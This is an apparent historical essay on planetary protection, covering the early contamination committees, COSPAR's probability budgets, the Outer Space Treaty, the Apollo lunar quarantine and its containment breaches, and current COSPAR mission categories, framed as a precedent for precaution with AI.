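# Planetary protection and the Apollo quarantine as precedents for precaution with AI

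## The first rules against contamination between worlds, 1957 to 1967

Planetary protection means preventing harmful biological contamination of other worlds by Earth, and of Earth by other worlds. Scientists asked for rules within months of the first satellite launch in 1957, and by 1967 a treaty obliged states to avoid such contamination. People who worry about advanced AI look to this history because governments spent money and accepted delays to guard against a danger that nobody had shown to exist and that might have done irreversible harm.

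Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms or organic material to another world, for example when bacteria travel to Mars inside a lander. Back contamination means bringing organisms from another world to Earth. Quarantine means keeping people or objects apart until time or tests show they are safe. Containment is the set of physical or technical barriers, such as sealed boxes, filters and airtight rooms, that keep something possibly dangerous from escaping. Precaution means acting against a serious or irreversible harm before there is proof that it will occur.

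### A fear for science

Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist who won a Nobel Prize in 1958, did much to start the effort to prevent contamination between worlds. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), a history written for NASA, traces Lederberg's alarm to a dinner in Calcutta with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane in late 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Haldane wondered aloud whether the Soviets would mark the fortieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution by setting off a thermonuclear bomb on the Moon. Lederberg took this as a sign that military and propaganda aims would override scientific ones in space. He began to campaign for international agreements and the sterilisation of spacecraft.

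He mainly feared a loss of knowledge. If a probe found bacteria on Mars, biologists would need to know whether they were Martian or had come along on the probe. Once Earth microbes had spread over the planet, even a careful later mission could not settle the question. In February 1958 the US National Academy of Sciences, partly at Lederberg's urging, warned against operations that would "compromise and make impossible forever after critical scientific experiments".

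The Academy's president referred the problem to the International Council of Scientific Unions so that nobody would have to persuade other countries to accept an American proposal. The Council set up the Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration (CETEX), which met in The Hague in May 1958. The committee's concerns about the Moon were mostly chemical. The Moon's whole atmosphere weighed perhaps 10 to 100 tons, so the exhaust from one landing could alter it, and a nuclear explosion could scatter radioactive products over the entire surface. The committee thought Earth microbes could not multiply on the Moon but might on Mars, which scientists then believed had water, nitrogen and enough sunlight for photosynthesis. CETEX asked that no craft land on Mars, by design or by accident, unless its builders had sterilised it first. The committee also discussed harm to Earth but did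 not regard it as a serious danger.

CETEX was temporary. In October 1958 the Council created a permanent body, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which took over the contamination question in March 1959. Politics affected COSPAR's early years, although Coustenis, Hedman and Doran (2024), in *Briefing and updates from the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*, describe it as an entity that ignores political considerations. The Soviets objected to the number of Western members and threatened to leave, but stayed after a bargain that gave each superpower a permanent vice-president. COSPAR could recommend standards but could not stop a launch. This was scientific self-governance, in which researchers set and largely police their own rules, without a regulator that can punish breaches.

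COSPAR asked the two space powers to look for ways to avoid carrying organisms to other planets, and NASA responded with a quarantine programme. The programme aimed to prevent forward contamination, in which Earth microbes could invalidate life-detection experiments or overrun a planet. Perry Stabekis, a contractor who worked for every NASA planetary protection officer up to the time of Meltzer's book, summed up the policy as "Planets for the sake of science".

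### WESTEX and the danger to Earth

In February 1959 Lederberg convened a smaller group at Stanford, the West Coast Committee on Extraterrestrial Life (WESTEX), which discussed the danger to Earth more fully. Its members included the chemists Melvin Calvin and Harold Urey and a young astronomer, Carl Sagan, who would later warn NASA about microbes from the Moon. WESTEX concluded that rigorous decontamination of outbound craft was essential and feasible. Its 1959 report also listed ways an alien microbe might do damage on Earth, such as by secreting antibiotics, giving off large amounts of carbon monoxide or nitrous oxide, or spreading as smallpox had among peoples with no immunity to it. Against these dangers it proposed only more research and strict monitoring of whatever came back. Even here, Lederberg and Sagan gave back contamination a slightly lower priority than forward contamination.

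One member, Norman Horowitz, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, thought that was still too high. He argued that a disaster on Earth required three improbable things: microbes had to exist on the planet, they had to be dangerous to humans, and humans had to be unable to cope with them if they escaped. The combined probability was therefore tiny. He weighed it against the benefits of free travel between planets, and said he would accept the risk of an early return trip if a slower schedule meant that no Martian soil reached Earth in his lifetime. He defended Columbus's voyage on the same grounds, arguing that Europeans would still have approved it had they known both that the crew would bring home syphilis and how much wealth the Americas would yield.

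Lederberg answered that his generation did not face Columbus's choice, because patience and modern laboratory methods would let it explore safely. The biophysicist Aaron Novick responded more angrily. He pointed to the myxoma virus, which at first killed 99 per cent of Australia's rabbits after its release in the 1950s, and said that syphilis might have done the same to Europeans.

Novick's example is weaker than it looks because myxoma came from other rabbits and was already adapted to animals much like its victims, whereas a Martian microbe would never have encountered a mammal. Horowitz's multiplication has a bigger flaw, since a small probability settles little until someone also weighs the size of the loss. Allan Brown, a scientist on a NASA biology committee, made this point about back contamination. Horowitz also had no data for any of his three factors. Lederberg's reply seems the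 best because it disputes how much precaution would require people to give up. The precautions he proposed would take time and money, but Horowitz had argued as if they would mean giving up the exploration of Mars.

### From sterility to a probability budget

NASA's first rule for outbound craft came in October 1959, when Abe Silverstein, its director of space flight programmes, ordered that payloads which might hit a celestial body "must be sterilized before launching". Microbes turned up inside resistors and capacitors, where sterilising gas could not reach them, so engineers on the Ranger Moon probes baked components at 125°C for 24 hours. Rangers 3, 4 and 5 all went through this treatment and all failed in 1962, and many people blamed the heat. Ranger's project manager had ranked 16 requirements, with reliability first and sterilisation fourteenth. By that November NASA had told the Ranger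 team to stop baking parts. It kept strict rules for the planets but gave up on killing every organism, and debate turned to what chance of contamination was acceptable.

The first answer was based in large part on what was technically possible. L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated that the best available methods could keep the chance of a surviving microbe to 1 in 10,000 per landing, and a NASA conference in 1962 adopted that as its goal. In May 1964 a COSPAR group met in Florence, where each participant gave a best estimate for the unknowns. COSPAR then recommended the same 1 in 10,000 for any craft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere, and 3 in 100,000 for an accidental impact by an unsterilised flyby or orbiter.

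In 1966 a COSPAR subcommittee proposed a ceiling on the whole enterprise. The probability of contaminating a planet of biological interest, over the entire period of biological exploration, should not exceed 1 in 1,000. Meltzer describes how this total became a budget:

| Level | Permitted probability |
|---|---|
| All nations together | $10 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| United States | $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
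| Soviet Union | $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| All other nations | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Each Viking flight, at first | $0.72 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Both Viking flights, after revision | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among flights according to the type of mission and the number of similar missions to come. The two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, started with a joint allowance of $1.44 \times 10^{-4}$ and got more because earlier Mariner flights had gone well. Together they then had almost half of the American allowance and a fifth of the world's.

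To check a flight against its allowance, planners multiplied a chain of estimates. The US National Academies, in a 2012 report, call this the Coleman-Sagan formula, after Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. One common version is

$$P_c = N_0 \times R \times P_S \times P_I \times P_R \times P_g$$

Here $P_c$ is the probability of contaminating the planet, $N_0$ is the number of organisms on the craft before sterilisation, and $R$ is the fraction that survive sterilisation. $P_S$ is the probability that an organism survives the trip through space, $P_I$ that the craft hits the planet, $P_R$ that the organism gets out of the craft, and $P_g$ that it grows. The product is strictly the expected number of growing organisms, but when that number is far below one, it is nearly the same as the probability of at least one.

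Take one Viking lander with its first allowance of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, and put in figures of the period from Meltzer. (This is an illustration and leaves out much that NASA's own models included.) Suppose that the lander is the only source of contamination, and be pessimistic: it reaches Mars, it breaks open, no microbe dies on the way, and every survivor grows. Jaffe did in fact put the probability of growth on Mars at about 1. Only $N_0$ and $R$ are then left. With 100,000 organisms aboard,

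$$R = \frac{7.2 \times 10^{-5}}{10^{5}} = 7.2 \times 10^{-10}$$

so the heat must cut the population tenfold a little more than nine times over. Spores sealed inside plastic needed up to 300 minutes at 125°C for each tenfold cut, which makes about 46 hours of baking.

Nobody had a good way to count microbes inside solid parts, and estimates for a lander of this kind ran from 100,000 to 1 billion. At the upper end, the same calculation gives about 66 hours in the oven. Lowering the growth term, $P_g$, from 1 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the time by 15 hours, which was a big difference to engineers who feared that heat would ruin their electronics. The Space Science Board, the Academy's advisory committee on space, regularly revised its estimate of growth as new data on the planets came in, but no instrument touched Martian soil in the 1960s.

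Some of the inputs came from experiments. NASA fired rocket engines that its contractors had loaded with bacteria, shot tiny iron particles at contaminated spacecraft materials to imitate micrometeoroids, and timed the death of spores in a vacuum chamber. The number of future flights, which determined how much of the allowed risk each flight could take, was a forecast. COSPAR assumed about 100 missions in 20 years. A 1967 estimate that the National Academies quoted in 2006 put the number of flights toward Mars by 2000 at 64, but far fewer flew. The ceiling of 1 in 1,000 was also a judgement, a compromise between the cost of cleaner spacecraft and the value of uncontaminated science, and COSPAR's scientists disagreed widely about where to set it.

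Nearly half of the budget belonged to the Soviet Union, which said that it decontaminated its spacecraft but gave few details. American scientists believed that Venera 3, after its controllers lost contact, crashed into Venus on 1 March 1966 along with a carrier section that the Soviets had never claimed to have sterilised. Tracking data suggested that an earlier probe, Zond 2, might have hit Mars. If it did, Meltzer notes, it would have released considerably more microbes there than COSPAR expected from all robotic exploration in the period.

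### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

COSPAR's numbers were recommendations from scientists. The binding text came from diplomats, in the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October. Its Article IX, in the official text published by the United Nations (2002), puts three main duties on states that bear on contamination:

- They must explore the Moon and other celestial bodies so as to avoid "harmful contamination" of them.
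- They must also avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter, and adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary.
- A state with reason to believe that its planned activity could harmfully interfere with other states' peaceful use of space must consult internationally before going ahead. Another state that suspects such interference may request consultation.

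Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty is loosely worded, and its drafters were worried about more than microbes. Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy*, trace the treaty to worries about nuclear contamination and physical interference. In *Contamination and the Outer Space Treaty*, the law professor Gorove (1971) notes that the contamination clause was a compromise between Soviet and American proposals, and suspects that this is why it is unclear. The article does not define harm, or specify to whom a thing must be harmful or who decides which measures are "necessary", so in practice each state decides for itself which measures to take. On consultation, Gorove found no procedure, no provision for deadlock and no duty to follow anyone's advice. *SPS International Agreements* interprets the duty to consult more strictly,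 and holds that a refusal would allow states to use the dispute procedures of the United Nations Charter, but it agrees that no state has a veto.

The treaty also provides no inspector. Article XII lets states visit one another's stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with advance notice and on a reciprocal basis. Such visits don't help with contamination, because a vehicle has already carried its microbes to Mars by the time it can be inspected there. It would have to be inspected at the factory on Earth. The treaty sets no penalty either. Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage to another state or its people, which would plausibly cover an epidemic, but it is hard to see what a court would award for a spoiled experiment on Mars. Gorove wanted a code of conduct and an international authority with the power to verify, adjudicate and halt, but the treaty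 includes neither.

The vague wording may have been necessary for agreement. Japan proposed that states exercise "maximum care" to preserve celestial environments, and its delegates thought that others refused because they feared limits on their future activities. The Moon Agreement of 1979 adopted stricter language, but by 2006 only 12 states had ratified it, and neither the United States nor Russia had. The Outer Space Treaty had 114 parties at the start of 2024, according to Coustenis and colleagues. COSPAR's policy is not law, but it gives those parties a working standard for Article IX.

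Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. It also requires a company's activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". So if a private lander contaminates Mars, other countries can hold its government responsible, even if the government did not own the lander. The article lets each state decide which agency supervises and by what standard. In 2019 Locke and colleagues found that the United States had still not made clear how it would supervise private missions to other worlds. Moro-Aguilar and Tennen, in *Planetary Protection*, count the failure of states to apply COSPAR's policy to private missions among the system's significant gaps.

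## The Apollo quarantine, 1963 to 1971

The Outer Space Treaty left each government to choose its own measures against contamination. The United States had to choose quickly because it planned to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home before 1970. Although hardly anyone involved expected to find life on the Moon, the United States built a laboratory to hold the crews and their rocks, isolated the astronauts of Apollo 11, 12 and 14, and tested Moon dust on living things.

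### From a warning to a requirement

In 1962 Sagan warned that astronauts might bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth. He admitted that the chance was extremely slim but thought that lunar microbes might "multiply explosively" in Earth's milder conditions and that taking the risk would be irresponsible. The National Academy of Sciences' Space Science Board called for a quarantine that June. According to Carter's *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001), NASA paid little attention until April 1963, when Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine asked about the danger at a budget hearing. NASA promised her studies but, according to Meltzer, did not follow through.

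On 29 and 30 July 1964 the Board held a conference with NASA, the Public Health Service, the Department of Agriculture, the Army's biological laboratories and several universities. The participants thought life on the Moon very unlikely but could not rule it out. They worried that a lunar organism might kill life on Earth directly or outgrow it, as crab grass takes over a lawn. They asked for at least three weeks of isolation for the astronauts and for airtight barriers around the samples. According to a New York Times report on the work of the historian Dagomar Degroot, which the Deccan Herald reprinted in 2023, they agreed that people would probably fail to contain a microscopic threat, and that a quarantine could at best slow its escape until scientists had a countermeasure.

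The Public Health Service, which had the legal power to keep infectious disease out of the country, turned this advice into a requirement. On 27 September 1965 James Goddard, who ran its Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, met NASA staff in Houston. Elbert King, a NASA geologist, argued that ultraviolet light, solar protons and heat had probably sterilised the Moon's surface. Goddard replied that microbes might survive in sheltered spots, and nobody could prove him wrong. He thought a strict quarantine was worthwhile even if it cost $50 million. When asked whether they would let Apollo astronauts into the country if NASA handled them like its Gemini crews, who had only orbited the Earth, Service officials said they would refuse. Soon afterwards a NASA engineering chief told his staff that they were "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the Earth", and that weight,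 cost and schedule were no excuse.

King turned out to be right about the Moon. He lost the argument because NASA had no samples to prove his point, and Goddard could keep the crew out until it had them.

That power did not last. In early 1966 NASA set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination (ICBC) to oversee the quarantine, under David Sencer, Goddard's successor in Atlanta. Pugel (2017), in *Restricted by Whom?*, counts eleven specified members: six from NASA, two from the Public Health Service, and one each from Agriculture, Interior and the National Academy of Sciences. The health and agriculture officials wanted final approval over anything that affected containment. After 18 months of negotiation they settled for much less. In August 1967 they agreed not to take any action that affected the lunar programme, such as refusing the crew entry, without the consent of every agency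 on the committee. This gave NASA, as a member, a veto. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before compromising containment, unless mission safety required otherwise. The health officials could still refuse to certify the laboratory.

### Paying for the laboratory

The Lunar Receiving Laboratory (LRL) began in February 1964 as a plan for a single clean room, ten feet by ten, for unpacking rocks. By October 1965 the plan had grown to an 86,000-square-foot building in Houston with a quarantine wing. In early 1966 two Republicans on a House subcommittee, James Fulton and Donald Rumsfeld, argued that NASA should use existing laboratories, and the subcommittee cut the funding. NASA surveyed eight sites, reported that none would be suitable without expensive new construction, and won the money back at a second hearing on 31 March. Carter notes that no member of Congress was willing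 to go on record against protecting the Earth. The Senate then cut the sum by $1 million, and the funds did not become available until late August, less than three years before the landing.

Published costs differ because some writers count only the building, and some convert to modern dollars. The conversions here use US consumer prices.

| Item | Dollars of 1965–66 | 2020 dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
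| Building, as NASA requested | 9.1 million | 75 million |
| Building, as Congress funded it | 8.1 million | 65 million |
| Special equipment, planned | 7 million | 58 million |
| Running costs per year, planned | 1.6 million | 13 million |
| Whole quarantine, Goddard's estimate | 50 million | 410 million |

George Mueller, NASA's head of manned space flight, told the March hearing that the chance of bringing back deadly material was "one in a hundred million". At a later hearing that year he said one in a billion. Nobody had the evidence to choose between the two figures, yet the choice affects whether the laboratory was worth its cost. If a lunar organism would have killed all 3.4 billion people then alive, and the laboratory would certainly have stopped it, then at Mueller's first odds the laboratory saved 34 lives on average, for about $3.6 million each in 2020 dollars. At his second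 odds, each life cost $36 million. US agencies now consider about $10 million a reasonable amount to spend to prevent one death, so the laboratory was worth its cost at the first odds but not at the second. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour the laboratory, and the chance that it leaked, which would count against it.

### Geologists against biologists

Geologists wanted higher air pressure inside the laboratory than outside, so that any leak would blow air out and keep dirt from Earth off the rocks. Biologists wanted lower pressure inside, so that any leak would draw air in and keep microbes from getting out. The biologists won, which infuriated the geologists. Staff handled the samples through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets. The cabinets were kept at lower pressure than the rooms, and the rooms at lower pressure than the outdoors. The chamber for opening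 the boxes of rocks held a near vacuum, which put about 15 pounds per square inch on its gloves. The gloves had to be thick and stiff, and they still developed holes. For later missions NASA built nitrogen cabinets at slightly above atmospheric pressure, which, according to the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), protected the samples but not the staff.

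The two camps also disagreed about how much rock to use up in safety tests. Outside scientists wanted a limit of 5 per cent of the samples, while NASA's medical director in Houston asked for 10. Walter Kemmerer, a NASA physician, calculated that the tests needed 1.2 kilograms to be 99.9 per cent reliable, but his calculation relied on a guess about how many microbes a gram of Moon dust might contain. The ICBC made the task easier in February 1967 by deciding to look only for infectious organisms, not for life in general.

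### From splashdown to release

On Apollo 11 the quarantine went roughly as follows.

1. On the way home the crew vacuumed the cabin. Canisters that absorbed carbon dioxide also filtered particles from the air.
2. The capsule came down in the Pacific on 24 July 1969. Swimmers sprayed disinfectant around its vents and hatch and passed in biological isolation garments, nylon suits with a respirator that filtered the air the wearer breathed out.
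3. The astronauts climbed into a raft, where a swimmer sprayed them with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. A helicopter took them to the aircraft carrier USS *Hornet*.
4. They walked into the Mobile Quarantine Facility, a converted travel trailer with low internal pressure and filtered exhaust. A doctor and an engineer stayed inside with them.
5. The samples flew ahead and reached Houston on 25 July. The trailer followed by ship, aircraft and truck, and the crew entered the LRL early on 27 July.
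6. Doctors examined the astronauts daily until 21 days after their first exposure to Moon dust.
7. Technicians put lunar material into culture media, tissue cultures and eggs, and exposed mice, quail, fish, shrimp, oysters, cockroaches and seedlings to it. If nothing grew and nothing sickened, the ICBC could recommend releasing the samples. If something did, more tests and a longer quarantine would follow.
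8. The ICBC agreed to release the crew on 11 August. Samples began going out to scientists on 12 September.

NASA's presentation *Apollo Lunar Quarantine Program* explains that the quarantine lasted 21 days because most disease agents on Earth cause symptoms within that time, and most of those that cause epidemics also spread within it. The rule would have missed anything as slow as leprosy, which can take years to cause symptoms.

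### The laboratory fails its rehearsals

Staff first rehearsed the full operation in October 1968, and many gloves failed. An inspection team under John Hodge then found 140 deficiencies, according to Carter, while Meltzer reports 72 mandatory and 91 desirable changes. In a larger simulation from 3 to 29 March 1969, no laboratory finished its work without at least one break in containment, and every mouse died. On 7 April Sencer told NASA's administrator that the health and agriculture agencies could not certify the building without "rather drastic changes", and he listed 22.

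Hodge had suggested testing the building with the bacterium that causes Q fever. The ICBC had based its safeguards on the plague bacterium, which is deadly but not especially tough. The Q fever bacterium survives harsh conditions, spreads through the air and can infect a person with fewer than ten cells, so it was a better stand-in for a lunar organism. Q fever usually makes people ill for days without killing them. NASA's managers in Houston objected strongly to the test, and the ICBC also advised against it. They had good reason not to risk an outbreak among the launch staff, but if they did not trust the laboratory to contain Q fever, they had little reason to trust it with an unknown organism. The 1964 conference had recommended trial runs with harmless microbes, which would have been a safe, though partial, test of containment.

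Certification then relied largely on paperwork. A team inspected the LRL in late May, NASA managers signed statements that their own areas were ready, and nobody from the ICBC went back to check. The National Research Council reports that technical staff thought another simulation in June was as unsatisfactory as the one in March, but the interim director declared it a success. The last manager signed less than 24 hours before splashdown.

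### The open hatch

The worst gap in the quarantine was at sea. The Public Health Service wanted the capsule kept shut until it was behind a barrier, which meant lifting it onto the ship with the crew inside. In October 1966 NASA found that no American carrier had a deck crane rated to do this in high seas. Its engineers also remembered Gus Grissom, who had nearly drowned when his Mercury capsule sank. So the crew would open the hatch in the water. The capsule would also vent to the atmosphere at about 10,000 feet on its way down, and again while it floated.

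The ICBC asked for filters, but NASA answered that a filter for the descent would be too heavy, at 30 pounds. Deke Slayton, who ran flight crew operations, said that with a filter on the floating capsule, carbon dioxide and heat would become unbearable within ten or twelve minutes. NASA offered the isolation garments and careful vacuuming instead. Sencer protested that an escape at this point would make the rest of the quarantine useless. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the ICBC considered recommending a delay to the landing but decided to insist on filters only for later flights. Wolf Vishniac, the Academy's representative, wrote that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we can not stop".

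NASA had a duty to keep its crew alive, and drowning was a much more likely danger than a lunar plague. By the spring of 1969, uncertainty was not enough to delay a launch, and the engineers had no time left for a new crane or a lighter filter. They would have had time if NASA had started earlier. Mueller admitted to Congress that NASA should have seen the need for a receiving laboratory in 1961, three years before it did.

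The rules for the laboratory also put the crew first: "The preservation of human life should take precedence over the maintenance of quarantine." If an astronaut became too ill for the doctors inside to treat, NASA would move him to a hospital. Sagan and the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a dangerous lunar infection could be the very reason an astronaut became that ill. NASA planned to treat patients on site as far as possible and had a panel of infectious disease experts on call, which made the problem less likely to arise but did not solve it.

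### The breaches

Moon dust clung to Armstrong's and Aldrin's suits, and they smelled it as soon as they took off their helmets in the lunar module. After the recovery, the crew found salt water inside their isolation garments, which suggests that the garments leaked. Shortly before the astronauts reached Houston, Terry Slezak, a photographic technician, picked up a film magazine that Armstrong had dropped on the Moon and got black dust on his bare hand. He and five other men went into quarantine. On 27 July a sample bag leaked and a drain overflowed. The next day a glove tore on a quail cage. On 31 July gloves ruptured and two more technicians joined the astronauts in quarantine. On 6 August a leaking autoclave line sprayed four people with contaminated liquid.

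Accounts differ on how many people these accidents exposed. Carter mentions two breaks that put six laboratory staff into quarantine, which matches the accidents of 31 July and 6 August but leaves out Slezak's group. The Deccan Herald gives Degroot's figure of 24 workers exposed in the weeks after the crew returned. Degroot's figure is the best total because it comes from the archives and covers more than two accidents. On 6 August, 19 people were in quarantine, including the astronauts and their support staff. This is consistent with Degroot's figure because staff kept handling quarantined samples into September.

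NASA had announced before the launch that it was taking all precautions, but the failures of containment were, in Degroot's words, "largely hidden from the public". NASA waited ten hours to report Slezak's exposure and concealed the presence of most of the people who were in quarantine by 6 August.

The Apollo 12 quarantine went no better. On 2 December 1969, 11 people had to move into the crew quarters because of a cut glove, and there wasn't enough room for everyone. According to the National Research Council, others escaped quarantine by running away before the guards arrived.

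### How good was the quarantine?

Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, concludes that the protocol looked like a success "only because it was not needed". In a passage in IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon, the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*, he argues that the most likely kinds of lunar microbe would have infected the astronauts and escaped both into the Pacific and from the Lunar Receiving Laboratory. John Rummel, twice NASA's planetary protection officer, told the New York Times that "we would have been toast" if the Moon had held organisms able to reproduce in the ocean.

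Other accounts judge the quarantine less harshly. NASA's presentation acknowledges a few leaks but says none of them compromised containment. Carter, who had worked at the LRL, writes that it "functioned well as a containment facility", though he calls it debatable whether it could have held deadly germs. This defense is reasonable for the torn gloves, since the laboratory had a second barrier around the first and most of the people who touched Moon dust went into isolation. But the capsule had no second barrier when it opened in the Pacific, and the people who ran away in December did not go into isolation.

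The 1964 conference had hoped only for delay, and the quarantine had some value by that standard. If an astronaut had caught a disease that caused symptoms within three weeks, doctors would probably have noticed while he had met only a handful of people, and could have started work on a treatment. The quarantine would have gained no time against an organism that thrived in seawater. Degroot's evidence is strong on whether microbes would have escaped, but it is much less certain whether they would have done any harm, because an organism from a dry and airless world might have died in the sea or found nothing it could use in a human body.

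*Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a more favourable view of a government that went to such lengths over a hypothetical danger. Christopher Kraft, NASA's best-known flight controller, thought the effort "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". His complaint is good evidence that outside pressure worked for a time. NASA's managers mostly thought the danger imaginary, but they built the laboratory because the Public Health Service could have stopped the crew at the border. The pressure stopped working when it threatened to delay the landing.

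### The end of the quarantine

The crews of Apollo 11 and 12 stayed healthy, and the test animals and plants showed no ill effects. Some plants grew faster in Moon dust because it contained nutrients. In January 1970 the ICBC agreed that crew quarantine could end. The Space Science Board reviewed the question in February and, by Pugel's account, found no reason to end the quarantine. NASA kept it for the next landing.

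That March, NASA reported that bacteria had died within ten hours of contact with dust from below the lunar surface. In May, LRL scientists found *Streptococcus mitis*, a harmless bacterium from the human mouth and throat, in a camera that Apollo 12 had retrieved from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been on the Moon since April 1967. They concluded that a technician had breathed on the camera before launch and that the bacteria had survived on the Moon. But given the laboratory's record, they could easily have contaminated the camera themselves in Houston. Lederberg had feared that contamination would cause this kind of confusion on Mars.

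Apollo 14 returned in February 1971, and its crew also stayed well. On 28 April, after searches for life in samples from three missions had found nothing, NASA announced that the ICBC would no longer require quarantine for crews or samples. By then, according to Pugel, about a quarter of the material Apollo would bring back had arrived. The tests could detect only organisms that would grow in a laboratory on Earth or harm the species tested, and the samples came from three sites. Still, the results were consistent with what scientists already knew about the Moon's lack of air and water. The breaches had added some evidence, because dozens of people had come into contact with Moon dust and no illness among them had ever delayed a release.

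## Planetary protection from Viking to 2026

NASA ended the lunar quarantine once it had Moon rocks to test. COSPAR has also kept revising its rules as evidence came in, sometimes making them stricter.

### From baked landers to categories

The two Viking landers of 1976 were probably the cleanest spacecraft ever sent to another planet. Technicians cleaned each one until its surfaces held no more than about 300,000 heat-resistant spores, sealed it in a capsule, and baked it at about 112°C for more than a day. The pessimistic calculations of the 1960s would have required even more heat, but by the time of Viking, NASA no longer assumed that every surviving microbe would grow on Mars.

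The Viking landers found cold, dry soil with harsh chemistry and no organic molecules that most scientists accepted as Martian. In 1978 the US Space Science Board estimated that an Earth microbe had less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of growing near the surface outside the polar regions. In the 1960s Jaffe had put that probability at about 1. A probability budget is not much use when estimates of one of its terms can differ that much, and in 1984 COSPAR replaced the budget with categories based on where a mission goes and what it does there. Ten years later it stopped asking for Mars landers to be baked as Viking's had been, unless they were looking for life.

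Later evidence supported stricter rules. Orbiters found signs of ice and possibly of recent water, so in 2002 COSPAR defined "special regions", places on Mars where Earth microbes might multiply or Martian ones might live. Hardware that touches a special region must be about as clean as Viking was. In 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorates, salts that can destroy organic molecules when an instrument heats the soil, as Viking's did. Viking's failure to find organic matter was therefore weaker evidence against life on Mars than it had seemed when COSPAR relaxed the rules.

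### How a mission gets its category

COSPAR (2026) published the current version of the policy in January. A mission's category depends on how much its target could reveal about the origin of life, how likely Earth organisms are to spoil that evidence, and whether the craft will touch the target.

| Category | Kind of mission | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life | BepiColombo, to Mercury | Basic documents; keep the spent rocket away from protected worlds |
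| II | Any mission to a body of interest where harmful contamination is a remote chance | JUICE, to Jupiter's moon Ganymede | A short plan, and reports on where the craft ends up |
| III | Flyby or orbiter at a body where Earth life might survive | Europa Clipper, to Jupiter's moon Europa | Clean-room assembly and a low chance of accidental contamination |
| IV | Lander on such a body | Phoenix, to Mars | Strict limits on microbes, and sterilisation of some parts |
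| V | Any mission that returns material | OSIRIS-REx, from the asteroid Bennu | Outbound rules only, or full containment if the source might harbour life |

An agency planning a Mars orbiter must either show that the chance of hitting the planet is at most 1 per cent over the first 20 years and 5 per cent over the next 30, or make the orbiter as clean as a lander. A lander may carry up to 500,000 spores, with no more than 300,000 on its surfaces. If it will look for living organisms or enter a special region, the surface limit falls to 30, either for the whole lander or for the parts involved.

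The number 30 comes from Viking's treatment, which is to say the ordinary surface limit followed by heat that kills all but one spore in 10,000:

$$\frac{300{,}000}{10{,}000} = 30$$

Engineers count spores before heating and use the known kill rate to calculate that 30 remain. A "spore" here means a microbe that survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows on a particular nutrient plate within three days. Many microbes do neither, so the count indicates cleanliness but does not give the total number of microbes.

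Planetary protection rules for the Moon have loosened considerably. Apollo's samples settled the question of back contamination, and lunar material now returns without restriction. COSPAR moved the Moon from Category I to Category II in 2008 because ice near the poles might preserve a record of early chemistry, but in 2021 it eased the rules for the rest of the Moon. Operators of landers bound for the poles or a permanently shadowed crater must list all organic materials carried in quantities above 1 kilogram. For other landers, they need list only volatile organic compounds and what the engines leave behind, and no lunar mission has to limit the microbes it carries.

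### Voluntary guidelines and icy worlds

In its previous revision, COSPAR (2024) kept the technical limits but changed the language around them, partly to avoid looking like a regulator. It described the policy as an "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard", replaced "requirements" with "guidelines", and allowed missions to tailor their controls if they still met the policy's objectives. It also cited Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for their companies. COSPAR now recommends that missions make their case to whichever body authorises them and share information with COSPAR.

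COSPAR's policy had never been legally binding, so calling it "voluntary" did not change its legal status. But COSPAR chose the word so that nobody could describe the policy as mandatory for meeting Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. This makes it harder for a government to tell a company that the treaty requires COSPAR's limits.

The 2026 revision did change the substance of the policy for icy worlds, which COSPAR defines as bodies with an outer layer mostly of water ice and enough mass to be nearly round. The old policy singled out Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus. Now every mission to an icy world starts in Category III or IV. It can move down to Category II only if its team shows that the chance of any part of the craft reaching a place warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. The earlier test was based on liquid water, but some brines stay liquid at temperatures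 too low for any known Earth organism to multiply.

JUICE passes COSPAR's temperature test easily. A study of Ganymede found that debris from a crash would need at least 7,000 years to sink to ice warm enough for microbes to multiply. Europa and Enceladus may have water close to the surface, so COSPAR doubts that a mission there could pass. If a mission fails the test, its planners must estimate how many microbes it carries, how many survive the journey and the landing, and how many reach warm ice and multiply. This is nearly the Coleman-Sagan chain of the 1960s. In 2012 the National Academies advised against such chains for icy bodies, on the grounds that nobody could estimate the factors well, and preferred a series of yes-or-no questions. The temperature test partly addresses this objection, because it settles many cases before anyone has to estimate how bacteria would behave on Europa.

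### Why agencies comply, and who might not

Space agencies follow COSPAR's policy without any threat of penalties, mostly because it protects their own research. An agency that spends billions looking for life on Mars doesn't want to find bacteria that its own spacecraft carried there. Agencies also help to write the rules. The panel behind the 2026 version included people from the American, European, Chinese, Japanese and Indian space programmes.

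Several agencies have made the policy binding on their own projects, which allowed NASA to enforce it on its Curiosity rover. Before the rover's launch in 2011, engineers opened a sterile box of drill bits to mount one in advance, without clearing it with the agency's planetary protection officer, Catharine Conley. She lowered the rover's category, which barred it from landing anywhere with ice within reach.

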